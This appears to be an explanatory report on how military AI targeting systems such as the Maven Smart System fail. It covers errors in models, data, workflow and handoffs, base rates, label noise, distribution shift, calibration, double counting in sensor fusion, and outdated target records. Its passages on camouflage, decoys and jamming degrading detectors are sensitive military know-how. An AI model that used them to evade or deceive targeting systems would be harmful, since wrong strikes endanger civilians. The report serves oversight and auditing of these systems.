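# Data quality and workflow design as failure points in military AI, and how they are tested and audited

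## From data to decision: the steps of a military AI system and the ways they fail

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs. Targeting, which means choosing what to attack and with which weapon, has drawn the most scrutiny. Most targeting software sorts information. It picks out vehicles and buildings in drone video, matches them with stored records, ranks the results and shows them to a person, who decides. Software that leaves the decision to a person is called a decision-support system.

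A military AI system can fail because a model mistakes one object for another. It can also work as its builders intended and still help to kill the wrong people, because a record is years out of date, the reviewer has too little time, or two offices each believe the other has checked. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 brought this second kind of failure to public attention. *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) reports that a preliminary military investigation traced the strike to an outdated database entry.

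People look for such faults through testing, audits and investigations. Testers run a system under conditions they control, before or during its use, to find out what it does. In an audit, a body that does not run the programme examines it, its data or its records. Investigators start with one accident and work backwards to its causes.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence, planning and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to automatically label objects in drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the fullest public account. It draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents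 and the company's demonstrations, so it is better evidence of what the software can do than of how units use it.

At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a good deal since. The data include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Maven's output is a map with marked objects. Yellow outlines mark possible targets and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A user can select a target, compare the distance, fuel and time to strike of the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, send the order and watch the result, all from one interface.

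Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or in a field such as space) uses Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. A senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October, a new licence opened the system to the whole Marine Corps (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO commands and several member states also have it, according to CNA's *Germany's Helsing to unveil AI-based military software as a rival to Palantir*. In November, Poland bought it for all its armed forces in a five-year deal that TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* values at roughly $300 million.

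Only some of this is machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The clearest case is computer vision, in which models learn from millions of labelled images to find and classify objects. The other is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots, which answers questions in plain English and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has filled that role in Maven. In 2026, during a dispute over terms of use, the Pentagon required its contractors to remove Claude, and CSIS found it unclear which model would replace it. The tool that ranks weapons for a strike is a recommendation algorithm, but public descriptions don't specify whether it learned from data or follows fixed rules.

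The rest is ordinary software: connections to data feeds, a map, user accounts, forms for passing a target along, and databases. A Blaze Media commentary describes the central store as a queryable database of objects, properties and links, and claims that analysts now work on those objects instead of interpreting the raw feeds. That looks overstated, since CSIS describes analysts who check the models' labels and can switch between sensor types within the platform.

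Maven's machine-learning components and its conventional software have separate histories. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, recounts that early users viewed Maven's detections in whatever drone-video software they already had, and that Google's algorithms stayed in use for a time under another company after Google left. An error attributed to Maven can come from a faulty image detection or a bad database entry, and the people who could fix one may not work on the other.

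### One target, from collection to damage assessment

This section uses the invented example of a building on the edge of a town that may be an ammunition store. US targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the path to a strike into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of which weapons would work, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment of the result. That edition predates most of Maven's spread through the services, so this section relies on public descriptions of Maven to show where the software enters the process.

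In the first step, long before anyone looks at the building, people draw boxes around objects in old images and name them. A model then adjusts its internal numbers until it reproduces those labels. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the early Maven models for Somalia learned from thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. The detector can later report only the categories people labelled, so if nobody labelled grain stores, it cannot report one.

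Then a satellite or drone photographs the town, and the detector marks the building and the trucks outside it. According to Defense One, the Pentagon's AI chief said that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with the detections already marked. The detector labels a vehicle as a truck but doesn't identify whose it is or what it carries.

A correct detection can still lead to a disputed strike. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, a Maven detector picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, according to Manson's book as cited by Shabibi. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle, and two men died. The survivor says that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review. The detector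 had correctly identified a vehicle, and the dispute is over whether the men in it were civilians.

Next, staff link the building to the military's existing records on it. Under the doctrine, each potential target gets an electronic folder of intelligence, planning and legal information, filed under an identity number in a national database. These records provide much of the important information about a building, because a barracks and a school can look alike from above. A separate no-strike list covers places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals and schools, and the Joint Chiefs expect staff to update it continuously.

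Analysts then review what the screen shows them, with varying care. Kraus recounts that one officer described to Manson how he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Planned targets also go through two formal checks. Vetting checks, with help from the intelligence agencies, whether the military has correctly understood what the target is. Validation checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

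Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or with possible civilian use, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies, and a commander may strike despite an agency's doubts. This is reasonable when analysts are scarce, but it depends on someone first recognising which targets are risky. A building may not look risky if its record is wrong but expresses no doubt, and it can also pass validation if nobody rechecks the description. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes the Joint Chiefs' manual on target development, which warns in bold type of strategic damage from a failure "to exercise due diligence".

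Planners then match a weapon to the building, and trained staff estimate the collateral damage, the harm a strike would cause to civilians and civilian property. The commander's legal adviser gives an opinion on the law and the rules of engagement. The commander approves the target, rejects it or changes the plan. Cases above a set level of expected harm go to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

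If considerable time has passed since validation, the doctrine gives the intelligence agencies another chance to raise their concerns. The crew or controllers must still positively identify the target before they fire, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Damage assessment follows the attack. Its first stage confirms that the weapon hit and estimates the physical damage, so a precise hit on the wrong building would count as a success at that point. The assessment addresses civilian harm later.

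Targets that turn up during operations go through a faster sequence, whose steps in the doctrine are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A single armed aircraft with its own sensors can complete most of these steps with much less coordination. Pentagon officials credit Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the Iran war, according to Harper. That is about 340 a day, and the doctrine requires each target to be validated and approved.

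### Four kinds of fault

Santoro distinguishes bad information, which would mislead a human and a machine alike, from a system that draws a wrong conclusion from good information, such as a model that classes every vehicle of one type as a legitimate target because combatants once misused one. Public argument tends to merge these two problems, but different people have to fix them. The distinction is still too coarse for analysing an accident, because Santoro groups lapses in verification with the wrong entry itself, although a lapse is something that people did or failed to do. Dividing failures into four kinds works better, and the examples that follow are all invented.

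A model error is a wrong output from a model whose input at that moment was correct. For example, a drone video clearly shows a combine harvester, but the detector labels it a rocket launcher.

A data error is a wrong, outdated or missing item in the data a system learns from, collects through its sensors or looks up. For example, a database might still list a building as a barracks although the soldiers left six years ago and a clinic moved in.

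A workflow error is a flaw in the steps, displays, default settings, alerts or time limits through which people use the system. This time the record includes a correct note about the clinic, but the screen hides notes by default and the analyst has forty seconds for each entry.

A handoff error occurs when information, or the responsibility for checking it, is lost as it passes from one person, unit, organisation or machine to another. For example, a patrol learns about the clinic and reports it to headquarters, which forwards the message to a targeting cell. Headquarters and the cell each assume that the other has updated the no-strike list.

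Three questions help to tell these apart. In the first, a "perfect model" is one that draws the best conclusion its inputs allow.

| Invented case | Would a perfect model have avoided it? | Would correct data? | Would a different process? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvester labelled as a launcher (model) | Yes | No, the video was good | Perhaps, with a careful second look |
| Clinic still listed as a barracks (data) | No | Yes | Perhaps, with a fresh check of old entries |
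| Note folded away on the screen (workflow) | No | No, the note was right | Yes |
| Report that nobody entered (handoff) | No | Yes, but the patrol already had it | Yes, with one named owner of the list |

The answer to the process question is yes for almost any accident, because some extra check could have caught the mistake. A yes therefore counts only if people could have made that check with the time and information they had. A handoff error is easy to mistake for a data error because it usually leaves a wrong entry behind, but in a handoff error somebody in the organisation already had the right information. When training data has wrong labels, the answer to both of the first two questions is yes, because the data error causes a model error.

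One accident can involve all four failures. Suppose the detector labels delivery vans outside the clinic as army trucks, which seems to confirm the old barracks entry. The screen shows that the two agree but hides the date of the entry. The patrol's report sits unread in another unit's inbox. Correcting any one of these faults might have stopped the strike, but an investigator who stops at the first will identify a real cause and leave the other three uncorrected. To prevent this, Santoro asks for a rule that no investigation can close with a finding about the data alone or the system alone.

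### Precision and base rates

Testers who know the right answers can count model errors in advance, unlike the other three kinds of failure, but the counts are easy to misread.

Suppose an area has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military and the rest harmless. A detector finds 90% of the military buildings and has a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 military buildings and 495 harmless ones, 585 in all, and misses 10 military buildings. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90 out of 585, or about 15%, so more than five in six flagged buildings are harmless.

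The same detector classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 buildings correctly, so its makers could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, even though a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

The low precision comes from the base rate, the share of military buildings among all the buildings searched. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

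If the same detector scans a compound of 200 buildings, 100 of them military, it flags 90 military buildings and 5 harmless ones, a precision of about 95%. Reaching even 50% precision in the original area would require cutting the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.9%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which area it was measured in. According to Kraus, more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, a precision below 50%.

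Even careful human review can leave many errors. If a reviewer rejects nine in ten of the false flags and keeps every real one, 90 military buildings and about 50 harmless ones go forward, so more than a third of the approved list is wrong. This assumes the reviewer has evidence besides the detector's output, such as a recent report from the ground. A reviewer who looks only at the same image will tend to make the same mistakes as the model, and an outdated record that happens to agree with the detector will make those mistakes look confirmed.

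## Training data and sensor data

A detector's detection and false positive rates apply only to the conditions in which they were measured. A change in terrain, season or camera angle can shift both rates substantially, often without any warning from the software. The cause is usually either the labelled examples used to train the model or the sensor data it receives during an operation.

### Labels

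A person who labels training images can miss an object, box something that isn't there, choose the wrong class name (such as "tank" for a truck) or draw the box badly, and some of these mistakes do much more damage than others. *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers added each kind of error to the labels of a public set of aerial images and trained a detector on the result. They measured its performance by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it makes false detections. Missing and spurious labels lowered the score by less than two points even at a noise level of 60%. Badly drawn boxes cut it nearly in half at a level of 30%, and wrong class names also did serious harm. The objects in this set are tiny, so a box that is slightly off can miss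 most of its object, and the damage may be milder for larger objects.

Human labellers can also share a misconception, which experiments with scattered errors do not capture. If labellers mark every milk tanker as a fuel truck, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

Maven had trouble labelling images from the start. Katrina Manson told The Wire China that the project first used volunteers from the armed services. Their work was inconsistent and not good enough, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. A series of companies then took over with varying success, and Manson says labelling problems persist.

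Careful labellers will disagree too if nobody has told them exactly what a class means. Suppose the instruction is to mark every "military truck". One labeller goes by green paint, another wants to see a weapon, and a third marks any lorry in a convoy. Quality controllers look for this by giving two people the same images and comparing their answers, but raw agreement is flattering when the class is rare. If two labellers each marked a random 5% of images as containing a launcher, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the images. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

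κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two labellers who agree on 94% of these images have a kappa of (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a high kappa is evidence only of consistency, because both labellers can make the same mistake if the image doesn't show what they need to see.

How specific labels must be depends on their use. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) writes that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Such labels need constant updating as an adversary modifies its equipment. She adds that negative examples, images of things that are not the target, often matter as much as positive ones, and that security classification rules routinely keep developers from the images they need for retraining. Shelby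 Pierson directed analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that took over Maven's image-recognition work in 2023. She describes these data problems as a supporter of computer vision, which she considers mature and wants the armed forces to use much more.

### Gaps in the examples

Even correctly labelled training data covers only what someone has photographed. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, notes that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. Armies seldom have that many pictures of an enemy's newest launcher. According to *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), military developers often work with small, sensitive datasets because relevant events are rare, access to the equipment is restricted and public sources offer little variety.

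Existing images tend to be taken from the same viewpoint. Defense One's story *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* notes that a military may have a lot of overhead imagery and very little of any other type, because the other types weren't useful on the battlefield.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much accuracy drops when networks are tested at a radar angle missing from their training data. It used images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds images from radio echoes and so works at night and through cloud. The images showed 40 types of civilian vehicle, with the radar looking down at 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° below the horizontal. Every network trained on 230 images per vehicle type, so that only the choice of angles varied. Networks that trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Accuracy averaged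 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

Spreading the 230 images over two or three angles didn't help, because each angle then had fewer images. This suggests that a developer who wants a detector to work from more angles has to collect more images.

When most vehicle types had training images at the test angle and a few did not, the network identified those few only 9.0% of the time at a 45° gap, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images. It classified most of their images as types it had seen from that angle. An air force's detector might therefore report a new launcher as a truck if it was trained on overhead pictures of every common truck but only roadside pictures of the launcher. This example extrapolates from civilian vehicles, but the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on what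 the vehicles are for.

Developers often fill gaps in training data with synthetic images, rendered from 3D models or produced with generative AI. These cost little but can be too tidy. A rendered tank might stand on plain grass, while a real one has a fence in front of it, a shed behind it and mud over its markings. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists background complexity, object appearance, sensor characteristics and scene composition among the differences that make detectors do worse on real images. Major Christopher Clark, an AI lead in the Marine Corps, similarly said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Officials Highlight ‘Problem-First’ Approach to AI Development* (2026) that prototypes trained on clean laboratory data often don't work well in the field, because real data is messy and keeps changing.

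### Distribution shift

These gaps all lead to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of a model's training or testing and the conditions of its use. An invented example shows how a test score can hide it. A detector is right about 95% of images taken in clear weather and 30% of images taken in snow. Its overall score is an average, weighted by how common each condition is in the test set:

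overall accuracy = (share clear × 95%) + (share snow × 30%).

If a detector is right on 95% of clear images but only 30% of snowy ones, it scores 88.5% on a test set that is 90% clear and 10% snowy. A buyer who sees only that score can't know that the detector fails on most snowy images. In a winter campaign where 80% of images show snow, it would be right 43% of the time. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy separately for each condition, but only for conditions they thought to include.

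Accuracy can collapse like this because a network uses whatever separates the classes in its training images, even if that is something other than the object. Shaya tested this by hiding the vehicles. MSTAR, the standard radar benchmark, contains ten types of military vehicle, and modern networks identify about 99% of the images correctly. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground around the edge, a network still gave the right answer for 73.3% of them, against 10% for guessing. Researchers have known about this flaw in MSTAR since 2004. Shaya found it in the newer civilian set as well, and then tested what happens when the ground changes:

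| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network did better in new scenes without the background, so the background was misleading it. The test is hard because it moves from two simple scenes to three cluttered ones. Other networks that use the same kind of radar image have also done badly on it, scoring between 12.9% and 33.6%, and a model first trained on about 180,000 radar images scored 16.8% in Shaya's own run.

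The best-known military case is a US Air Force trial that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, described in 2021. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing it at a slant. When it then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time". Simpson was more worried that the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and he blamed the training data.

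This is an anecdote from a general's remarks, and it doesn't include the number of images or a definition of accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the angle. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test.

Military Times also reports the most widely cited figures for Maven, which come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. These figures don't separate missed objects from false alarms, so precision can't be calculated from them. Like the 88.5% in the example, the 60% doesn't show how accuracy varies with conditions. If it is an average over all conditions, and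 accuracy in bad ones was 30%, accuracy in good ones was about 68% if a fifth of the images came from bad conditions and 90% if half did.

The comparison with people is less reliable than it looks. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also argued that algorithms and analysts weren't comparable, because an algorithm can search far more ground than any analyst and leave a person to check what it finds.

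Manson's own reporting shows that models performed worse when they were used in a new place. According to *Point, click, destroy*, their success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine in 2022, Manson told The Wire China, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow, and they couldn't distinguish tanks whose turrets had been blown off, so they were no help in assessing damage. The scores began to recover after the US team gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its vendors retrain the models.

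All these Maven figures describe models from 2024 or earlier. Current models are probably better, but public figures showing by how much are hard to find. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as NGA's director, told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the agency runs its models, and that delays had fallen by 80% in a year, which is a measure of speed rather than accuracy. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that will "meet or exceed" human performance as one of Maven's objectives but gives no figures.

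More recent accounts are mixed. Manson told The Wire China that NGA's models can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, after a collection effort that began in 2023, but that accuracy at sea "is not where anyone would want it to be". In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she says that automatic target recognition on board US drones "has not been successful", partly because the algorithms arrive late and are hard to fit to many different drones. A 2025 Air Force experiment tested software that plans attacks rather than recognising targets. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the software produced a plan in 10 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for a person, but that some plans left out necessary factors, such as whether the weather suited infrared-guided weapons.

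### Noise, jamming, camouflage and decoys

A well-trained model still depends on the quality of its sensor data. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that an object his agency has to identify fills about 0.02 percent of a satellite image. In an image that covers one square kilometre, that is about 200 square metres, which a small cloud can hide completely. At sea, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking if the vessel has only one camera, according to Manson.

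An enemy can also attack the link between the sensor and the user. Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with noise, and Manson told The Wire China that drones in Ukraine now run on fibre-optic cable because of it. Kraus notes that satellites are less likely to be affected, which is one advantage of the satellite images that Maven began to use in 2020. A jammed feed can mislead people even if it contains nothing false. If a unit's position stops updating, its marker may stay in place on the map, and the user can't tell whether the unit has halted or lost its signal unless the display shows the age of the last report.

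Transponder data can be similarly ambiguous. Friendly aircraft carry transponders to answer a coded radio query, so an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot used older automation without machine learning. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) reports that the inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment.

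Camouflage is designed to degrade sensor data. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 303 real photographs of military vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several types of sensor. Detectors trained only on uncamouflaged vehicles did much worse on these photographs. The team, from the Dutch research institute TNO, then used image-editing AI to add camouflage to its training images. The mean average precision (mAP) score rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. It rose by only 4.4 points for multi-spectral covers, after the team had adapted the editing model with 14 pairs of images.

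Most of those photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, where the vehicle is clearly visible and the difficulty is identifying its type. The gains may not carry over to the different task of spotting a hidden vehicle from the air.

Ukrainian developers work on that second task. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". He considers it effective in massive offensives, where the targets are in the open. Matviyuk gave no test results to support his estimate, but he builds semi-autonomous drones and has no obvious motive to understate how well they work. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

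An inflatable decoy launcher has the outline of a real one, so a model may label it "launcher" because the image doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart. Better training on ordinary photographs won't fix that, but a thermal sensor might, because a launcher with a running engine is warm and an inflatable one usually isn't.

### Sensor fusion and double counting

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that after almost 36 years in targeting he still looks for several overlapping sources before he accepts an identification. Agreement among several sources makes a wrong identification less likely, as long as the sources make their mistakes independently.

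In the earlier search of 10,000 buildings, 100 of them military, the detector flagged 90 military buildings and 495 harmless ones. If a second sensor has the same 90% detection rate and 5% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first's, both sensors will flag 81 of the military buildings and about 25 of the harmless ones. Counting only the buildings that both flag raises precision from about 15% to about 77%.

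If the second feed is instead the first one under another name, such as the same drone video relayed through an ally's system, it flags the same 585 buildings and precision stays at 15%. A user who mistakes the two feeds for separate confirmations will wrongly believe that a flagged building is probably military.

In general, each sensor multiplies the odds that a building is military:

odds after both readings = odds before × L₁ × L₂.

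Here L₁ is the first sensor's detection rate divided by its false positive rate, which is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds before any reading are 1 to 99. L₂ must measure what the second sensor adds once the first has reported, so it is 18 for an independent sensor and 1 for an exact copy. Most real pairs fall in between. If the second sensor finds the same 81 military buildings but repeats half of the first one's false alarms, because haze and tarpaulins affect both in the same way, about 248 harmless buildings pass both checks and precision is only 25%.

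Shared origins can be hard to see. Two models may have learned from the same faulty labels, or two written reports may rest on one intercepted call. This concern is more pressing for Maven because it both sends and receives detections. NGA feeds Maven's detections into several other platforms, and CSIS describes a Palantir example in which the Maven Smart System takes in detections from an outside AI system. A detection could in principle leave Maven, pass through another system and return as what looks like new evidence. Neither account describes this happening. To rule it out, every detection would need a tag that records the original sensor, time and model and stays attached through each transfer. The software would also have to count distinct origins instead of feeds.

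### Labelling contracts and dataset documentation

NGA has responded to weak labels largely by buying more labels. NGA's *Contract Announcements* records a one-year contract with Scale AI in July 2024 to label data for Maven. That September, NGA (2024) invited bids for Sequoia, its largest labelling programme so far, worth up to $708 million over up to seven years. The agency awarded the contract to Enabled Intelligence in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* reports that the company was founded in 2020 and specialises in labelling for classified systems.

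The sum is a maximum, equivalent to about $100 million a year. It also covers language models and office automation, so the share for target recognition is smaller. More labels will help only if they fill gaps in the training data. Another million images of desert roads, taken from the usual height, would do little to improve a detector's performance in a forest.

NGA also wants to convert the structured observations that its analysts already record into labels. This would supply expert judgement with little extra work, but it would also pass the analysts' mistakes to the model. The labels would probably be most plentiful for places the agency already watches closely.

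Dataset documentation, a written record kept with the images, costs far less than new data. It states who collected the images, when, where and with which sensor. It also explains what each label means, how often the labellers agreed, and which conditions are rare or missing. A planner could then see, before sending a detector north, that it was never trained on images of snow. Shaya recommends that anyone who publishes an accuracy figure also report the score with only the background visible, the score with only the vehicle visible, and the gap between training and test angles.

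NGA has adopted something similar for finished models. Its accreditation scheme uses a standard "model card" that briefly summarises each model. By the time of a MeriTalk report, the agency had accredited two models, one of them from its own Maven programme. In Small Wars Journal, the defence analyst Branko Ruzic goes further and argues that military contracts should require documented data sources. However, documentation can only reveal gaps in the data, not fill them, and it has to reach the people who decide where to use the model. Classification rules, which already keep images from developers, could easily prevent users from seeing descriptions of those images.

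### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each output. The scores are well calibrated if they match the real success rate, so that about 90% of the outputs with a score of 90% are correct. Testers check this by sorting outputs into bands by score and comparing each band's average score with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each band:

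ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of outputs in band *b* and *N* is the total. If the program in the 2021 Air Force trial gave every output a score of 90% and was right 25% of the time, its error was 65 percentage points. Developers can usually shrink such an error by rescaling the scores until they match the results on a set of images with known answers.

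The correction holds only for conditions like those in that set. Suppose the snow detector gives every output the same score, and its developers calibrate it on the mixed test images. The score becomes 88.5%, which is right on average. In a campaign fought entirely in snow, the screen would still show 88.5%, but the detector would be right only 30% of the time. Ruzic suggests that displays should add a margin, such as "92% confident with ±15% calibration error based on training distribution". That margin also holds only for conditions like those in training. Users also need rules for acting on a score, but Pierson finds little doctrine for this, so organisations fall back on manual review.

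Another safeguard is to detect inputs unlike the training set. A network turns each image into a long list of numbers before it assigns a label. Software can measure how far a new image's numbers are from those of the training images and raise an alert above a set threshold. A low threshold produces constant alerts, while a high one misses some unusual images. Camouflage is a particular problem because the numbers for a vehicle that looks like a bush may be close to those for thousands of training images of bushes, so the vehicle triggers no alert.

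Some of these checks don't need the image. The viewing angle of a military radar system is known, as Shaya notes, so software could compare it with the angles in the training set and warn the user when the gap exceeds, say, 15°. Software could check the season, terrain and sensor type in the same way if the dataset's documentation recorded them.

Somebody must still decide what to do after an alert. During the war in Ukraine, US forces were able to retrain their models, and in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* Manson describes them pressing Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms overnight. The full repair took longer. Russia invaded in February 2022, and according to Kraus, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began frequently passing likely targets to the Ukrainians in May. Updates can be even slower in peacetime because, as Pierson complains, approval processes freeze a model in the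 version that passed. Her complaint is fair, but nobody has much time to test a model retrained overnight.

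## Stored records that are wrong, old or unconnected

A reference record is a stored entry that people and systems look up and treat as true. Even a perfect model gives a wrong answer if it relies on a false record, such as one that still lists a clinic as a barracks.

False records and false training labels do harm in different ways. A model learns from thousands of labels, so the correct ones can partly outweigh the false ones. That may be why the aerial-image detector lost so little accuracy when researchers removed or invented many of its labels. When software looks up a building, it usually finds a single entry, with no others to outweigh an error. Testers can check a sample of records to estimate how many in the whole database are wrong, but not to identify which of the unchecked ones are. Records are much easier to repair, though, because an analyst can correct one in minutes, while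 a model keeps what it learned from a bad label until its developers retrain it.

### What a record needs

A useful record needs at least five qualities. The failures in this table are invented.

| Quality | Requirement | Example of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The entry was true when someone wrote it | A clerk types in the coordinates of the building next door |
| Currency | The entry is still true | The soldiers have left and a clinic has moved in |
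| Completeness | The entry includes every fact that matters to the decision | It describes the barracks but omits the families living on the top floor |
| Known origin | The entry gives the source and date of each fact | Three reports support the entry, and nobody can see that all three rely on one informant |
| Connection | The entry links to other records that bear on it | A list of clinics includes the address, but the target record has no link to it |

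Outdated records are the hardest of these to recognize from their text, because the text stays the same when the facts change. The date of the last edit can also mislead. An analyst who corrected the spelling of a town's name last month may have left a ten-year-old observation unchanged, so each record needs a separate date for when someone last checked the facts.

Knowing a record's origin helps people correct mistakes, though it doesn't guarantee that the record is true. When an informant turns out to have lied, analysts can find everything that rests on his reports only if the entries name him as their source.

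### How records age

Suppose 2% of the sites in a database change use each year and nobody rechecks them. A record that was accurate at the start has this chance of being wrong after *t* years:

chance of being wrong = 1 − 0.98ᵗ.

After seven years the chance is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. Among 1,000 such records, about 130 would be wrong.

The 2% rate is invented, and real rates must vary widely. A runway rarely changes use, while a rented office may get a new tenant every few years. At 10% a year, more than half of seven-year-old records would be wrong. War probably speeds up these changes, since armies leave barracks that the enemy knows about and displaced families move into empty buildings.

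At the 2% rate, analysts would have to recheck every site about every two and a half years to keep each record's chance of being wrong below 5%. If the database held 100,000 sites and each check took two hours, that would be 80,000 hours of work a year, or about 45 people working full time. An agency with fewer people could start with old entries for buildings near homes, where a mistake would do the most harm.

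### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency, about 300 metres away. No AI was involved. George Tenet, then CIA director, explained the error to a US congressional committee that July.

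According to Tenet, CIA officers had the correct street address of the procurement agency but not its position on the map. One of them estimated the position from the pattern of house numbers on nearby streets, a method far too rough for aiming a bomb, and picked the wrong building.

Reviewers then checked several military and intelligence databases for protected sites at that location. The embassy had moved there in 1996, but the databases still listed it at its old address across the city, so the reviewers found no problem. Some American officials knew where the new embassy was, but nobody consulted them about this target.

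The first mistake was inaccurate information and the second was outdated records. Correcting either one would probably have prevented the strike. Checking several databases added little protection because they all contained the same outdated address, much as two feeds from one drone can't confirm each other. This explanation comes from the government that carried out the bombing, and China's government has never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

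### MIDB and MARS

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which has long been the main US store of information on foreign forces, bases and infrastructure. In November 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the DIA's plan to replace the database.

By then MIDB was more than 20 years old. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) reports that it relied heavily on manual updates, couldn't use machine learning and couldn't store all the information that forces needed. Hundreds of intelligence, planning and operations systems, including targeting tools, connected to it, so one wrong entry could reach many users.

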